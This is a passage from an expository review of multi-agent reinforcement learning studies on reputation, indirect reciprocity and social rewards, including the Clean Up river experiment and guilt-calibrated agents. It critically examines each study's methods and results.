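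Introspection raised cooperation to at most 75%, although almost 90% of the agents learned to treat good and bad partners differently. Some became discriminators and others adopted the mirror-image rule. The imagined payoff is the same for both rules, because agents following either one cooperate with their copies and get the full bonus. Under stern judging, a discriminator and its copy are both labelled good, while an agent with the mirror-image rule and its copy are both labelled bad.

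Fixed discriminators can settle this question, so the two remedies work well together. With α = 0.6, Anastassacos and colleagues needed only 5% fixed agents to reach at least 90% cooperation. (Five per cent of ten agents is half an agent, so this result must come from a larger group.)

### Learning to assign labels

The study's last experiment removes the central party. Instead, a randomly drawn third agent judges each encounter and labels both players. For each player, the judge sees the player's action and the other player's label, and has to learn which label to give for each of the four possible combinations.

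Judges receive no direct reward for judging well. A judge benefits from a useful label only if others treat the labelled agent differently because of it, that agent learns to cooperate as a result, and the two later meet. Meanwhile, the learners quickly discover that defecting benefits them. Once everyone defects, labels carry no information about partners, and agents have nothing from which to learn a good norm.

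Without fixed discriminators or introspection, the agents did not learn to cooperate. When half the group were fixed discriminators, the learners still cooperated only 30% of the time. Introspection alone did better than fixed discriminators alone, but the agents' strategies remained uncoordinated. With half the group fixed and introspection set at α = 0.6, cooperation reached 80%.

In this last setting, the agents agreed on image scoring rather than stern judging in 75% of cases, and combined it with the discriminator strategy. Anastassacos and colleagues describe this combination as a stable equilibrium, although, as shown earlier, it is not stable in the ordinary donation game. The fixed agents and the introspective reward probably kept it stable here, since half of the population could not abandon the discriminator strategy and the learners' rewards favoured cooperation in any case. More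 recent systems also work without a predefined rule for judging others, including the one in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

### Why the learners missed a stable outcome

Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the failure under the imposed norm to defection also being stable. They add that agents behave erratically early in training, so their first experiences do not reliably predict what others will do later, and that a Q-learner does not anticipate changes in others' behaviour. Defecting therefore looks better from the start, and the group settles on it.

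This explanation assumes that cooperation was a stable outcome that the learners failed to reach. But the condition for stability, γ > c/b, comes from a model in which Geng and colleagues let each agent see its own label as well as its partner's. The learners in the 2021 experiment appear to have seen only their partner's. The paper's notation for strategies includes the agent's own label, which gives 16 strategies, but in its description of the learning algorithm, the states are the opponents' reputations. A learner with only those states can represent just four of the 16 strategies.

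Leaving the agent's own label out of the state matters because a Q-learner judges an act partly by the value of the state that follows. If the state includes that label, an act that earns a good label leads to a state with a higher value, and the agent credits the act with the difference. If the state is only the label of a new partner, drawn at random, its average value doesn't depend on what the agent just did, so the agent gives the act no credit for the good label it earned.

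The agent receives the help that follows one round late and credits it to whatever it is doing then. The table shows the effect for one learner among nine fixed discriminators, with b = 5, c = 1 and an exploration rate of 0.1. The learner's partners are labelled good, apart from rare labelling mistakes.

| Action the learner currently favours | Share of rounds with a good label | Payoff in a round when it cooperates | Payoff in a round when it defects |
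|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | 95% | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| Defecting | 5% | −0.75 | 0.25 |

A learner that favours cooperating averages 3.8 points a round and one that favours defecting averages 0.2, so this learner clearly ought to cooperate. Yet within each row, defecting earns 1 point more, because the act being evaluated doesn't change the agent's current label, which depends on its previous act, or the help it receives, which depends on that label.

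The difference is always −c, whatever the norm, the benefit or the discount factor. By the stability test in the previous section, always defecting is therefore the only stable outcome for these learners, even among agents that reward a good label. If they also saw their own label, helping a good partner in the same situation would be worth 0.99 × 5 − 1 = 3.95 points more than refusing. The experiment therefore shows that a norm which makes cooperation stable for agents that can see their own standing may not do so for agents that cannot. It does not show that Q-learners fail to reach an outcome that is stable for them.

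The same learners did cooperate when a fifth of the group was fixed, possibly because they learned the value of a good label indirectly, through the unequal updating that produces false cooperation in the one-shot game. An agent that favours cooperating has a good label and attributes most of the help it receives to cooperating. If it switches to defecting, the help stops, and its estimate for defecting soon falls below its estimate for cooperating.

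Here unequal updating would lead agents toward a policy that actually yields higher rewards, but only while they explore little enough to keep the updates unequal. Anastassacos and colleagues used a single exploration rate, so their results cannot confirm this explanation.

A broader version of the credit problem affects other learning methods too. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, call it the influence attribution problem. An agent's action changes its reputation, which changes how others treat it, which changes their reputations, and the effects return as rewards only after that. They trained a single learner against opponents with fixed rules, in a version of the donation game where agents choose how much to give. Whenever the best policy was to treat partners differently, several standard methods failed, and each settled on giving everyone the same amount.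 One of these was the method from *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which scales an agent's rewards by its reputation.

The opponents were fixed, so changes in their behaviour cannot explain this failure. Lin and colleagues had the learner model how its opponents respond to reputations and use the model to calculate how each action would affect later rewards. In their hardest setting, where the learner also had to rate others, it earned 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. When each pair met only once per episode, so that an act could affect later rewards only through reputation, it earned 79%. These learners are more complex than Q-learners with a small table, but the result suggests that linking later rewards to a good reputation is a hard problem separate from coordination.

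### Crediting help to the act that earned it

In the experiments in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Systems of Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2023), each encounter has one donor and one recipient, so an agent that helps loses payoff in that encounter and can benefit only in a later one. Smit and Santos point out that an agent might be the donor several times in a row and learn that helping only lowers its payoff. They dealt with this credit problem by changing the Q-learning rule.

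They solve this by having a recipient credit whatever it receives, including nothing, to its own most recent act as a donor. Suppose an agent values helping good partners at 2, with a learning rate of 0.1. If it helps three times before receiving anything, the estimate falls to 1.19. When a partner then gives it 5, the agent raises the estimate to 1.57. An ordinary Q-learner would have no estimate to update at that point, because a recipient takes no action.

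The method works because, under norms that ignore an agent's previous label, its current label depends only on its latest act. Apart from errors, the help it receives now therefore results from that act. The agent does not need to see its own label, and later rewards count in full. But the designers built the link between an act and its later reward into the method, whereas the agents in the 2021 study had to discover it.

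Smit and Santos suggest that learning was simpler in the 2021 study because its agents were donors and recipients at the same time. The analysis above suggests that this made learning harder. The help an agent received in a round was a response to its previous action, but the payoff arrived in the same round as its current action and was easy to credit to that action instead.

The table shows the long-run estimates this crediting rule produces when all other agents are discriminators, with b = 5 and c = 1. The estimates are for a population where nobody makes errors and agents are donors and recipients equally often, so each one is the average of an act's cost and the help it brings.

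| Norm | Help a good partner | Refuse a good partner | Help a bad partner | Refuse a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Simple standing | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Shunning | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Image scoring | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Helping good partners has the higher estimate under all four norms. Refusing bad partners does too, except under image scoring.

The simulations in the 2023 paper match this pattern. Fifty agents played with b = 8 and c = 1 for 5,000 episodes of 2,500 encounters. They learned to cooperate quickly under stern judging and simple standing, much more slowly under shunning, and not at all under image scoring. The agents' initial estimates averaged 8, far more than any act could earn in the long run. Such optimism can produce false cooperation, but the agents under image scoring began with equally optimistic estimates, so optimism alone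 cannot explain why the other groups cooperated.

This work was mainly about fairness between groups. Each agent belonged to either a majority, with 90% of the population, or a minority, and norms could judge acts toward the two groups differently. Under one such norm, which applied image scoring within a group and shunning between groups, about half of the majority learned to refuse bad members of their own group and the other half learned to help them. Smit and Santos note that their stability analysis would have missed this outcome because it assumes that all members of a group follow the same strategy. Learners can therefore reach stable outcomes that the analysis leaves out, and they can also fail to reach outcomes that it includes.

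For their full study, *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) ran 50 simulations of 250,000 encounters for each setting, with learning and exploration rates of 0.1. When b was ten times c, learners under stern judging and its close variants came close to the levels of cooperation and fairness predicted by the stability analysis. Learners fell well short of the predicted levels under some other norms that should support cooperation.

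At lower ratios, the outcome under stern judging depended heavily on how many agents started with estimates that made them discriminators. A better crediting rule therefore removes only one of the two obstacles. Agents may learn the value of a good label, but that value is small until enough others act on labels. In the 2021 study, the fixed agents did this from the start, and here the initial discriminators do. Unlike the fixed agents, the discriminators can unlearn their strategy, so their success shows that the strategy can survive among learners.

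### Repeated partners and uncertain incentives

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, obtained cooperation from Q-learners that saw only their partner's label and had no special crediting rule. Their agents played a two-player public goods game, in which each player can put 4 coins into a common pot that is multiplied by a factor f and divided equally. With f = 1.5, contributing costs a player 1 coin net and gives the other player 3, so the game is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. With f = 0.5, both players do best if both keep their coins, and with f = 3.5, a player earns more by contributing, whatever the other does.

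The group again had ten agents, and the norm was stern judging. At f = 1.5, the Q-learners defected without labels but soon cooperated reliably when they had labels, and fixed discriminators made little difference. Orzan and colleagues attribute the contrast with the 2021 result to the smaller gap between the payoffs of mutual cooperation and mutual defection in their game (2 coins instead of 4 points). This explanation is unconvincing because a benefit of only three times the cost should make cooperation harder to learn.

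Two other differences seem more important. In each training epoch, one pair of agents played 200 rounds. After the first round, the label an agent saw recorded how its partner had just treated that agent, so the experiment is closer to direct reciprocity than to cooperation among strangers. The exploration rate was also 0.01, a tenth of the earlier value, which makes unequal updating stronger. The lower exploration rate cannot be the whole explanation, since the learners without labels had the same rate and defected.

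Q-learners with an introspective reward and no labels contributed only 51% of the time at f = 1.5, even though the weight on the imagined payoff was 0.9, far above the threshold c/b = 0.33. The agent draws its imagined action separately from its policy, so the bonus does not depend on the action it has just taken. This result supports the explanation given above for the 50% cooperation at maximum introspection in the 2021 study.

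Orzan and colleagues then replaced the tables with deep Q-networks and trained them on values of f from 0.5 to 3.5. At f = 1.5, the networks contributed 78% of the time without labels or any other aid. A single network estimates values for all the games, and contributing is the more rewarding choice in half of the range, so the network may have generalized contributing to games where defecting is more rewarding. Labels raised contributions further, but this is weak evidence for reputation because contributions were already high without them.

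The results changed when agents observed f with a random error that had a standard deviation of 2. In a game with f = 1.5, an agent therefore saw a value below 1 about 40% of the time and a value above 2 equally often. The table shows how often the agents contributed.

| True value of f | No aid | Labels | Introspective reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 22% | 31% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 33% | 45% | 49% |
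| 3.5 | 40% | 65% | 78% | 83% |

Labels doubled contributions at f = 1.5, but most agents still defected. At the same f, increasing the share of fixed discriminators raised contributions gradually, to 41% when they made up 30% of the group, 64% at half and 98% at nine tenths, with no sudden jump at 20%.

Both remedies also increased contributions at f = 0.5, where contributing leaves both players worse off, though the effect of labels alone was not statistically significant in that game. With 90% fixed discriminators, contributions reached 45%. The fixed agents acted on the same inaccurate observations and often mistook this game for one in which they should contribute.

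### Learners that see their own label

*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) challenges the 2021 result most directly. Random pairs from a population of 500 Q-learners played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma under an imposed norm, with no fixed agents or bonuses. Each agent saw both its own label and its partner's. The population learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, but ended up defecting under image scoring, shunning and the norm that labels everyone bad. The last norm serves as a control because its labels carry no information.

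Discriminators and defectors competed at first, but once there were enough discriminators, the whole population switched quickly to cooperation. This took fewer discriminators under stern judging than under simple standing, which fits the previous section's calculation that stern judging gives agents a much stronger incentive to refuse bad partners.

The learning algorithm also mattered. Chiva Gil compared several variants under stern judging, at benefits from two to eight times the cost. The population was more likely to reach the tipping point when updates were noisy, or when agents corrected their estimates of frequent actions more than those of rare ones. The effect of noise fits the evidence that fluctuations help learners escape mutual defection. The effect of unequal updating is more ambiguous because it can also sustain false cooperation. The control with uninformative labels would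 therefore be worth repeating for each variant.

Chiva Gil concludes that earlier studies were too pessimistic about reputation among learning agents. The table compares the experiments that used tables of Q-values under stern judging, without fixed agents or introspection.

| Study | Agents | b/c | Labels the learner sees | Act credited with help received | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | 10 | 5 | Partner's | Current act | Almost no gain from the norm |
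| Orzan and colleagues | 10 | 3 | Partner's | Current act | Cooperation, with 200 rounds per partner |
| Smit and Santos | 50 | 10 | Partner's | Last act as donor | Close to the predicted level |
| Chiva Gil | 500 | Not given for the main runs | Own and partner's | Current act, plus the value of the new label | Cooperation after a tipping point |

The three later studies all connect an act to its consequences more closely than the first does, through a partner that stays the same, a rule that credits help to the right act, or a label that shows the agent its own reputation. But the studies also differ in population size, payoffs, exploration and how agents update their estimates. Chiva Gil finds that both the state and the algorithm matter but gives no separate figure for the effect of the agent's own label. Adding only that label to the 2021 design would show how much of the original failure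 was due to its absence.

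## Agents rewarded for how they judge their own conduct

Ordinary Q-learners must learn from experience that a good reputation benefits them, and they often fail to. Designers can avoid this problem by giving agents a self-assessment signal. One example is the introspective reward, which does not depend on what other agents do. Other signals are based on how an agent's conduct compares with that of its group, or on how much harm it causes a partner.

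The most detailed test of this idea is a Google DeepMind experiment in which trained agents and people had to keep a river clean. McKee, Hughes and colleagues first reported it in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), and Hughes, Zhu and colleagues reinterpreted its results in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025).

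### The river and the orchard

In the game Clean Up, five players share a grid of 23 by 16 squares with a river and an orchard. Each player usually sees only part of the map and earns one point for every apple it collects. The more pollution builds up in the river, the more slowly apples grow. Players can clean the river, but they have to leave the orchard to do it. Cleaning earns no points, and any player can collect the apples that grow as a result.

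In the agents' version, new pollution appears with a probability of 0.5 at each step. Apples grow fastest when the river is clean, and their growth rate falls linearly as pollution spreads, reaching zero when it covers 32% of the river.

To check the incentives in the human version, McKee and colleagues separated players who cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode from those who cleaned less. The table shows the average number of apples a player ate per episode.

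| | All four others cleaned | None of the others cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Player cleaned | 372 | 150 |
| Player cleaned little | 466 | 110 |

Free-riding on four cleaners brought a player over 90 extra apples. But when nobody else cleaned, a player who cleaned ate about 40 more apples than one who didn't. Unlike defection in the donation game, free-riding here seems to benefit a player only when enough others are cleaning. A selfish player therefore has a reason to clean a very dirty river, so we should expect some cleaning even from players who don't care about reputation. These figures come from observed play, so differences in skill may also have affected them.

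### A penalty for falling behind

Each agent in the experiment has a running tally of its recent cleaning. The tally shrinks by 3% at every step and rises by 1 if the agent cleans. An agent that cleans on 15% of its steps therefore has an average tally of 5. At each step, the agent compares its tally with the group average and adds this amount to its reward from the game:

reputation reward = −2.7 × (amount below the average) − 0.18 × (amount above the average)

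The two weights are typical values. Each agent drew its own weights at random, the first between 2.4 and 3.0 and the second between 0.16 and 0.20. The table shows the result for three agents in groups with an average of 5.

| Agent's tally | Calculation | Reputation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.7 × 3 | −8.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.18 × 3 | −0.54 |

The penalty for a shortfall is 15 times the penalty for an excess of the same size. An agent with a tally of 2 loses the equivalent of eight apples at every step until it catches up.

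Hughes and colleagues link this reward to competitive altruism, the theory that people compete to appear more generous than their peers. The formula does not quite fit that theory, because an agent also loses a little reward when it is more generous than average. It does best by matching the average, so its incentive is more to keep up with its peers than to outdo them.

The formula also gives the maximum reward of zero to a group in which nobody cleans. Suppose all five tallies are zero and one agent cleans once. Its tally rises to 1 and the group average to 0.2. The cleaner is 0.8 above the average and loses 0.14 points, while the other four are 0.2 below it and lose 0.54 points each. They can reduce their loss by cleaning too.

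The reward thus penalizes agents for differing from the group, whether the group cleans or not. This resembles a stag hunt more than a donation game, but it strongly favors more cleaning, because each agent loses much more by cleaning less than the others than by cleaning more. The cleaning still has to start, which could happen through random exploration or because agents have a selfish reason to clean a very dirty river.

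The designers supplied both the norm and the motive to follow it. The agents did not have to learn that cleaning is good conduct, because the tally counts only cleaning. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their agents had more help than the Q-learners under stern judging, which also had an imposed norm but got no reward for a good label.

### Identifiable and anonymous groups

McKee and colleagues compared two conditions. In the identifiable condition, players could tell one another apart and see how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, they had much poorer information about the others.

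For each condition, the researchers trained a population of 120 actor-critic agents, each with its own neural network and a discount factor of 0.99. Each training episode included five agents drawn at random. They then stopped the learning, divided each population into 24 groups of five and observed each group for seven episodes.

The 120 human participants also played in 24 groups of five. After completing tutorials, they played seven episodes of about two minutes in each condition, and half of the groups started with the anonymous one. They received half a penny per point on top of a fixed payment. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour and five bars showed everyone's recent cleaning. In the anonymous condition, all the other players had the same colour and participants saw only their own bar.

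The table gives the averages per group and episode.

| Measure | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | People, anonymous | People, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 299 | 422 | 337 | 396 |
| Collective return (points) | 339 | 604 | 982 | 1,227 |
| Territoriality | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Turn-taking | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The human game had longer episodes and faster-growing apples, so only the differences between conditions are comparable. All four measures changed in the same direction for agents and people. Identifiable agents cleaned 41% more and earned 78% more than anonymous ones. Among people, the increases were 18% and 25%.

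In this game, anonymous human groups cleaned 85% as much as identifiable ones and earned 80% as much, so Hughes and colleagues overstate the effect of anonymity when they conclude that it "destroys" human cooperation.

The difference between conditions was statistically significant for both agents and people (p < 0.0001), but the evidence is weaker for the agents. The human comparison used 24 separate groups, each of which played in both conditions. The agent comparison used only one population per condition, whose members had trained together. The test shows that these two populations behaved differently, but not how much the result would vary if the researchers trained new ones.

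### Training time and the onset of cooperation

Each agent trained for 100 million steps, equivalent to 100,000 episodes. Neither McKee and colleagues nor Hughes and colleagues report when during training the agents began to clean more. Training episodes began with a fully polluted river and an empty orchard, so nobody could eat until someone had cleaned. Test episodes began with a clean river and a full orchard, as they did for the human players.

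People needed far less practice than the agents. Hughes and colleagues found no significant change in collective return between the first and last episodes that the human groups played in each condition. Whatever made identifiable people clean more seems to have taken effect within minutes. The trained agents reproduce the difference between the two conditions, but the experiment does not show that people and agents arrive at it through similar learning.

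### What anonymity changed for the agents

For people, anonymity limited what others could see of them. For the agents, it interfered with the calculation of their own reward.

The two accounts of the experiment describe this interference differently. According to McKee and colleagues, an anonymous agent received information about another agent's cleaning only when the other agent was within nine squares. According to Hughes and colleagues, heavy noise corrupted the information. The results are identical, so the two accounts presumably describe the same runs.

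In either case, the poorer information was also used to calculate the reputation reward. Suppose one agent is eating apples while another cleans the river ten squares away. Under the 2021 description, the eater's estimate of the group average leaves out this new cleaning, so its penalty for falling behind is too small. The anonymous agents may have cleaned less only because their penalty for not cleaning was unreliable.

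Someone who cares about reputation responds to what others can see, but the penalty in the model depends on what the agent can see of others. It would be just as large if nobody else could observe the agent. A better test would leave the reward calculation accurate and hide the tallies only from the agents' observations. Any remaining drop in cleaning would then come from agents knowing less about one another.

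Hughes and colleagues argue that earlier reward-based models of cooperation in Clean Up could not explain the effect of anonymity, because those models do not depend on identifying individuals. But the reputation reward doesn't depend on identities either, since it uses only an agent's own tally and the group average. An agent that dislikes unequal earnings might also cooperate less if it had equally poor information about what others earned. The 2025 paper does not claim that its model is the only kind that could fit, or that reputation necessarily explains the human behaviour.

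The human participants seem to have cared about being observed. On a seven-point scale, their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous. However, the five bars also showed them whether others were doing their share and whether the river needed another cleaner. In the questionnaire, 94% of participants said they had paid attention to the five bars, compared with 33% for the single bar. Because the experiment changed the colours and the bars together, it cannot separate the effect of reputation from the effects of these other uses of the information.

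### Is the built-in motive only a nudge?

Hughes and colleagues report that by the end of training the reputation reward was small compared with the reward from apples. They conclude that the agents had no real preference for altruism, and that the reputation reward mainly helped them discover cleaning.

Agents that keep up with the average incur little penalty by the end, but the threat of a larger one could still keep them cleaning. Similarly, a fine that deters everyone from speeding raises no money, yet drivers may speed again if the police stop enforcing it. The small penalty therefore does not show that the reputation reward was only a nudge. Researchers could test this by removing the reward after training and letting the agents continue to learn. If it was only a nudge, the cleaning should last. Neither account of the experiment reports such a test.

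The claim is also hard to reconcile with the published formula. Identifiable groups earned 604 points in 1,000 steps, or about 0.12 points per agent per step. As the example above shows, a single cleaning action in an evenly matched group lowers the reward of each of the other four agents by 0.54 points at that step. These groups performed 422 such actions per episode, so the penalties should have exceeded the points from apples unless all five agents cleaned at the same steps. The agents' actual reward was therefore probably on a smaller scale than the formula implies.

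Another question is how agents could acquire such a motive if nobody built it in. In earlier work mentioned by Hughes and colleagues, Wang and colleagues let evolution adjust the extra rewards of agents in Clean Up. Altruistic rewards did not evolve when selection depended only on each agent's own earnings, but they could when the success of group members was linked. Self-interested agents might therefore not keep such a motive if they could choose their own rewards.

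### Taking turns

A group can share the cleaning by dividing up the river or by taking turns. McKee and colleagues measured both. For turn-taking, they scored each visit to the river by how many visits others had made since that player's last one. A visit scores 0 if the same player also made the previous visit, and 1 if others made at least four visits in between. The group's score is the average over all visits.

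If five players visited equally often but in random order, the score would average about 0.59. The identifiable agents scored 0.75, which suggests they were taking turns. The people scored 0.62, barely more than a random order would give. Some human groups clearly took turns, and one example reached 0.78, but on average the evidence for turn-taking is much weaker for people than for the agents. Hughes and colleagues nevertheless present turn-taking as the solution both adopted.

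They suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn than territories. A cleaner's return to the orchard is a reliable cue that someone else should go to the river, because it will soon fill up again. Five agents moving at random are very unlikely to stay in five separate parts of the river long enough to discover that territories work.

The reputation reward is a simpler explanation for part of the agents' rotation. If one agent did all the cleaning, the other four would fall far below the average and receive heavy penalties. Past cleaning also soon stops counting, so every agent has to return to the river regularly. An equal division into territories would also satisfy the formula, so the reward alone does not determine how the agents share the work.

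Territoriality fell from 0.58 to 0.42 in the identifiable condition. If all five players visit the river, this score is 1 divided by the average number of players who visited each square, so these values correspond to about 1.7 and 2.4 players per square. Some of this change may reflect the additional cleaning, because players who spend more time in the river will probably cross paths more often.

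Groups that took turns more also earned more. In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for 47% of the effect of identifiability on the agents' returns and 29% of its effect on people's. These figures are correlational because the researchers did not test groups that had to take turns. More cleaning could have raised both turn-taking and returns.

### The punishment tool

Players in both conditions could also punish one another by issuing a "ticket". When a human player issued one, that player lost 4 points and the target lost 40. Among the trained agents, the issuer lost 1 point and the target lost 50.

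Hughes and colleagues say they did not vary this tool because they wanted to study a reputation mechanism that works without punishment. But tickets were available in every condition, so their experiment does not show that the mechanism worked without punishment. Neither account reports how often players used tickets.

Identifiability could make punishment more effective, because players can see who is not cleaning and ticket them, which gives everyone who expects a ticket a reason to clean. The threat of punishment could therefore explain some of the difference between the human conditions.

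Tickets could also affect the comparison of returns, because each one removes 44 points from a human group. If collective return includes these losses, six more tickets per episode in the anonymous condition would be enough to explain the entire 245-point gap. The measure of cleaning does not include these losses, so the increase in cleaning is more trustworthy evidence of cooperation. Experiments that vary punishment directly are better suited to measuring its effect.

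### Guilt calibrated from human data

The designers chose the weights in the reputation reward. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, instead tried to derive the strength of a guilt signal from human data. Their signal is based on the harm an agent's choice causes a partner.

The data came from *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (Gädeke, Willems and colleagues, 2026). Participants saw a safe amount of money and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. In some rounds they chose for themselves alone, in others they chose for themselves and a partner, and in the rest the partner seemed to choose for both, but an algorithm made the choice. When the lottery was chosen for both players, chance determined each player's outcome separately. Participants regularly rated how happy they felt.

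When a lottery turned out badly for their partner, participants were less happy if they had chosen it themselves than if the partner had chosen it. Gädeke and colleagues found this difference in 40 people outside a brain scanner and in another 44 inside one. They interpret it as guilt, though they did not ask participants what emotion they felt.

Mehta and Shah estimated the difference again with a simpler analysis of 40 people from the scanner data. They got 1.118 points on a happiness scale from 0 to 100, with a standard error of 7.39 and p = 0.44. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to 16, so this estimate does not even establish that the effect is positive. They then used 1.118 as the weight w in a reward for artificial agents:

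chooser's reward = own payoff − w × partner's shortfall

The shortfall is the amount by which the partner's payoff falls below the lottery's average, and it counts only if the chooser took the lottery. Suppose a lottery pays 25 or −5, for an average of 10. If the partner gets −5, the shortfall is 15 and the chooser loses 1.118 × 15 = 16.8 points. This happens half the time, so the average penalty is 8.4. The chooser should take the lottery only if its average payoff exceeds the safe amount by more than 8.4.

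Pairs of agents took turns choosing in episodes of 20 rounds. They trained for 20,000 episodes with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change an agent's behaviour. Mehta and Shah compared four weights.

| Weight w | Advantage the lottery needs in the example | Safe choices | Combined return per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.1% | 22.7 |
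| 0.5 | 3.75 | 15.0% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 39.8% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 8.4 | 45.9% | 18.4 |
| People choosing for both | – | 48.4% | – |

The weight from the human data came closest to human behaviour, which Mehta and Shah take as support for their method. But safe choices rose steadily with the weight, so a slightly higher weight would probably have come even closer. They also ran each setting with only one random seed, so the gap between 39.8% and 45.9% may be partly due to chance.

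A more basic problem is that the weight depends on the units of the happiness scale. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would have behaved almost as if they had no guilt signal. Nothing in the method justifies equating one point on a 100-point scale with one unit of the partner's money.

The human benchmark may not reflect guilt either. Gädeke and colleagues found that people in the scanner sample took the lottery about as often when choosing for themselves and a partner as when choosing for themselves alone, though the other sample was slightly more cautious when choosing for both. Ordinary dislike of risk could therefore explain most of the safe choices. The artificial agents have no such dislike built in, so the guilt penalty may be reproducing choices that people made mostly to avoid risk.

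The task is also not a social dilemma, because the lottery and the safe option each have the same average payoff for both players. A selfish agent that maximizes its own average payoff therefore also maximizes its partner's. Agents without guilt had the highest combined return, although the other agents' returns may include the guilt penalty. The experiment shows that a guilt penalty can make agents more cautious on another's behalf, but making cautious choices in this task is not the same as cooperating.

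Mehta and Shah report that differences in total returns appeared early in training and differences in safe choices more slowly, without giving episode numbers.

### Using one's own experience to judge how others are doing

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) also adds a social term to agents' rewards. Each agent uses its own experience to estimate how well others are doing, but does not judge its own conduct.

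Many earlier methods make agents cooperate by having each agent's reward depend partly on other agents' rewards, which it can see directly. Mohamed and colleagues withhold those rewards. During training, an agent receives the others' observations and actions, and it learns a model that predicts its own reward from its own observations and actions. It then uses this model to estimate the others' rewards. An agent that has learned that eating an apple brings 1 point will estimate that another agent gets about 1 point for eating one.

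The estimates replace the true rewards in standard social preferences. A benevolent preference rewards an agent when others do well, and inequity aversion penalizes it when it earns either more or less than they do. Like the reputation reward, inequity aversion compares an agent with its group, but it compares earnings rather than cleaning.

The researchers tested these preferences in Clean Up with five agents and a slightly larger map. They trained PPO agents for 5 million steps in eight separate runs per method. The table shows average returns per episode at the end of training, with 95% confidence intervals for the group totals.

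| Learners | Collective return | Return of the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| No social preference | 248 ± 198 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 ± 289 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimates added to the reward | 1,512 ± 140 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimates used to weight policy updates | 1,286 ± 141 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 ± 107 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 ± 93 | 252 |

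Agents without a social preference rarely cleaned. Benevolent agents that added the estimates to their rewards earned almost exactly as much as those with access to the true rewards. This is the best-controlled comparison in the table because the two methods differ little except in the source of the information.

Agents could earn high returns without sharing the work equally. Among the benevolent agents with true rewards, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples. The inequity-averse agents with estimates each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. A benevolent agent has no reason to avoid fixed roles if they raise the total return, whereas inequity aversion penalizes the unequal earnings those roles produce.

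These inequity-averse agents also had the advantage of a look-ahead, which the ones with true rewards lacked. It adds an estimate of what each agent will earn in the future. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even though apples are about to grow for it. Agents that have recently eaten then seem too far ahead, and if they strongly dislike being ahead, they may stop eating altogether. The higher return in the last row may therefore come more from the look-ahead than from the use of estimated rewards.

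The look-ahead failed when agents could see only a 15-by-15 window around themselves. Inequity-averse agents then stopped cooperating, although their estimates of others' rewards were as accurate as before. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation. Benevolent agents that used the estimates to weight their policy updates maintained their returns.

The method works best when everyone values the same things. Mohamed and colleagues tested it with different values by making apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents. Agents using estimated rewards still earned about as much as those given the true ones, and they shared the returns more evenly. But the two agents that valued apples more did not eat more of them.

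The same researchers also tested whether a social term can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to other agents. In Commons Harvest, a game in which apples regrow only near other apples, they rescaled each agent's own reward and gave it no information about the others. The average collective return rose from 211 to 302, and rescaling scored higher than any other method on a measure that combines total return and equality. An extra reward can therefore improve a group's results just by changing the scale on which agents learn. The DeepMind experiment had no comparable control, so it is unclear how much of its agents' cleaning depended on comparing themselves with others.

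## Reward and punishment from other agents

Players in the river experiment could fine one another in every condition, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) varied punishment directly in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, where learning agents could punish their own partners, agents in other games, or both. Every population learned to cooperate when punishing a defector increased the punisher's reward, and ended up defecting when it reduced that reward.

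### Five agents that can punish

Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each setting 20 times with a population of five agents, which played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes. At the start of each episode, every agent either chose a partner or got one at random, then played ten rounds with it. After each round, agents decided whether to punish.

Under direct punishment, each player decides whether to punish the other. Under third-party punishment, the simulation draws two agents that took no part in the game, and each decides whether to punish one of the players. When a population has both forms, every player faces two possible punishers per round. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested direct punishment, third-party punishment and both together, each with and without partner choice.

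An agent had up to three deep Q-networks, one each for choosing a partner, playing and punishing. The punishing network received only the latest moves of the two players in the game it was evaluating. The playing network received the latest moves of the agent and its partner. In populations with third-party punishment, it also received their reputations. Agents that chose their partners could see everyone's reputation.

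An agent's reputation was a running total that never reset. An agent gained 1 point for cooperating and 2 for punishing a defector. It lost 1 point for defecting and 3 for punishing a cooperator. Dasgupta and Musolesi call punishing defectors just and punishing cooperators unjust. They fixed these judgements in advance, so the agents did not have to agree on them.

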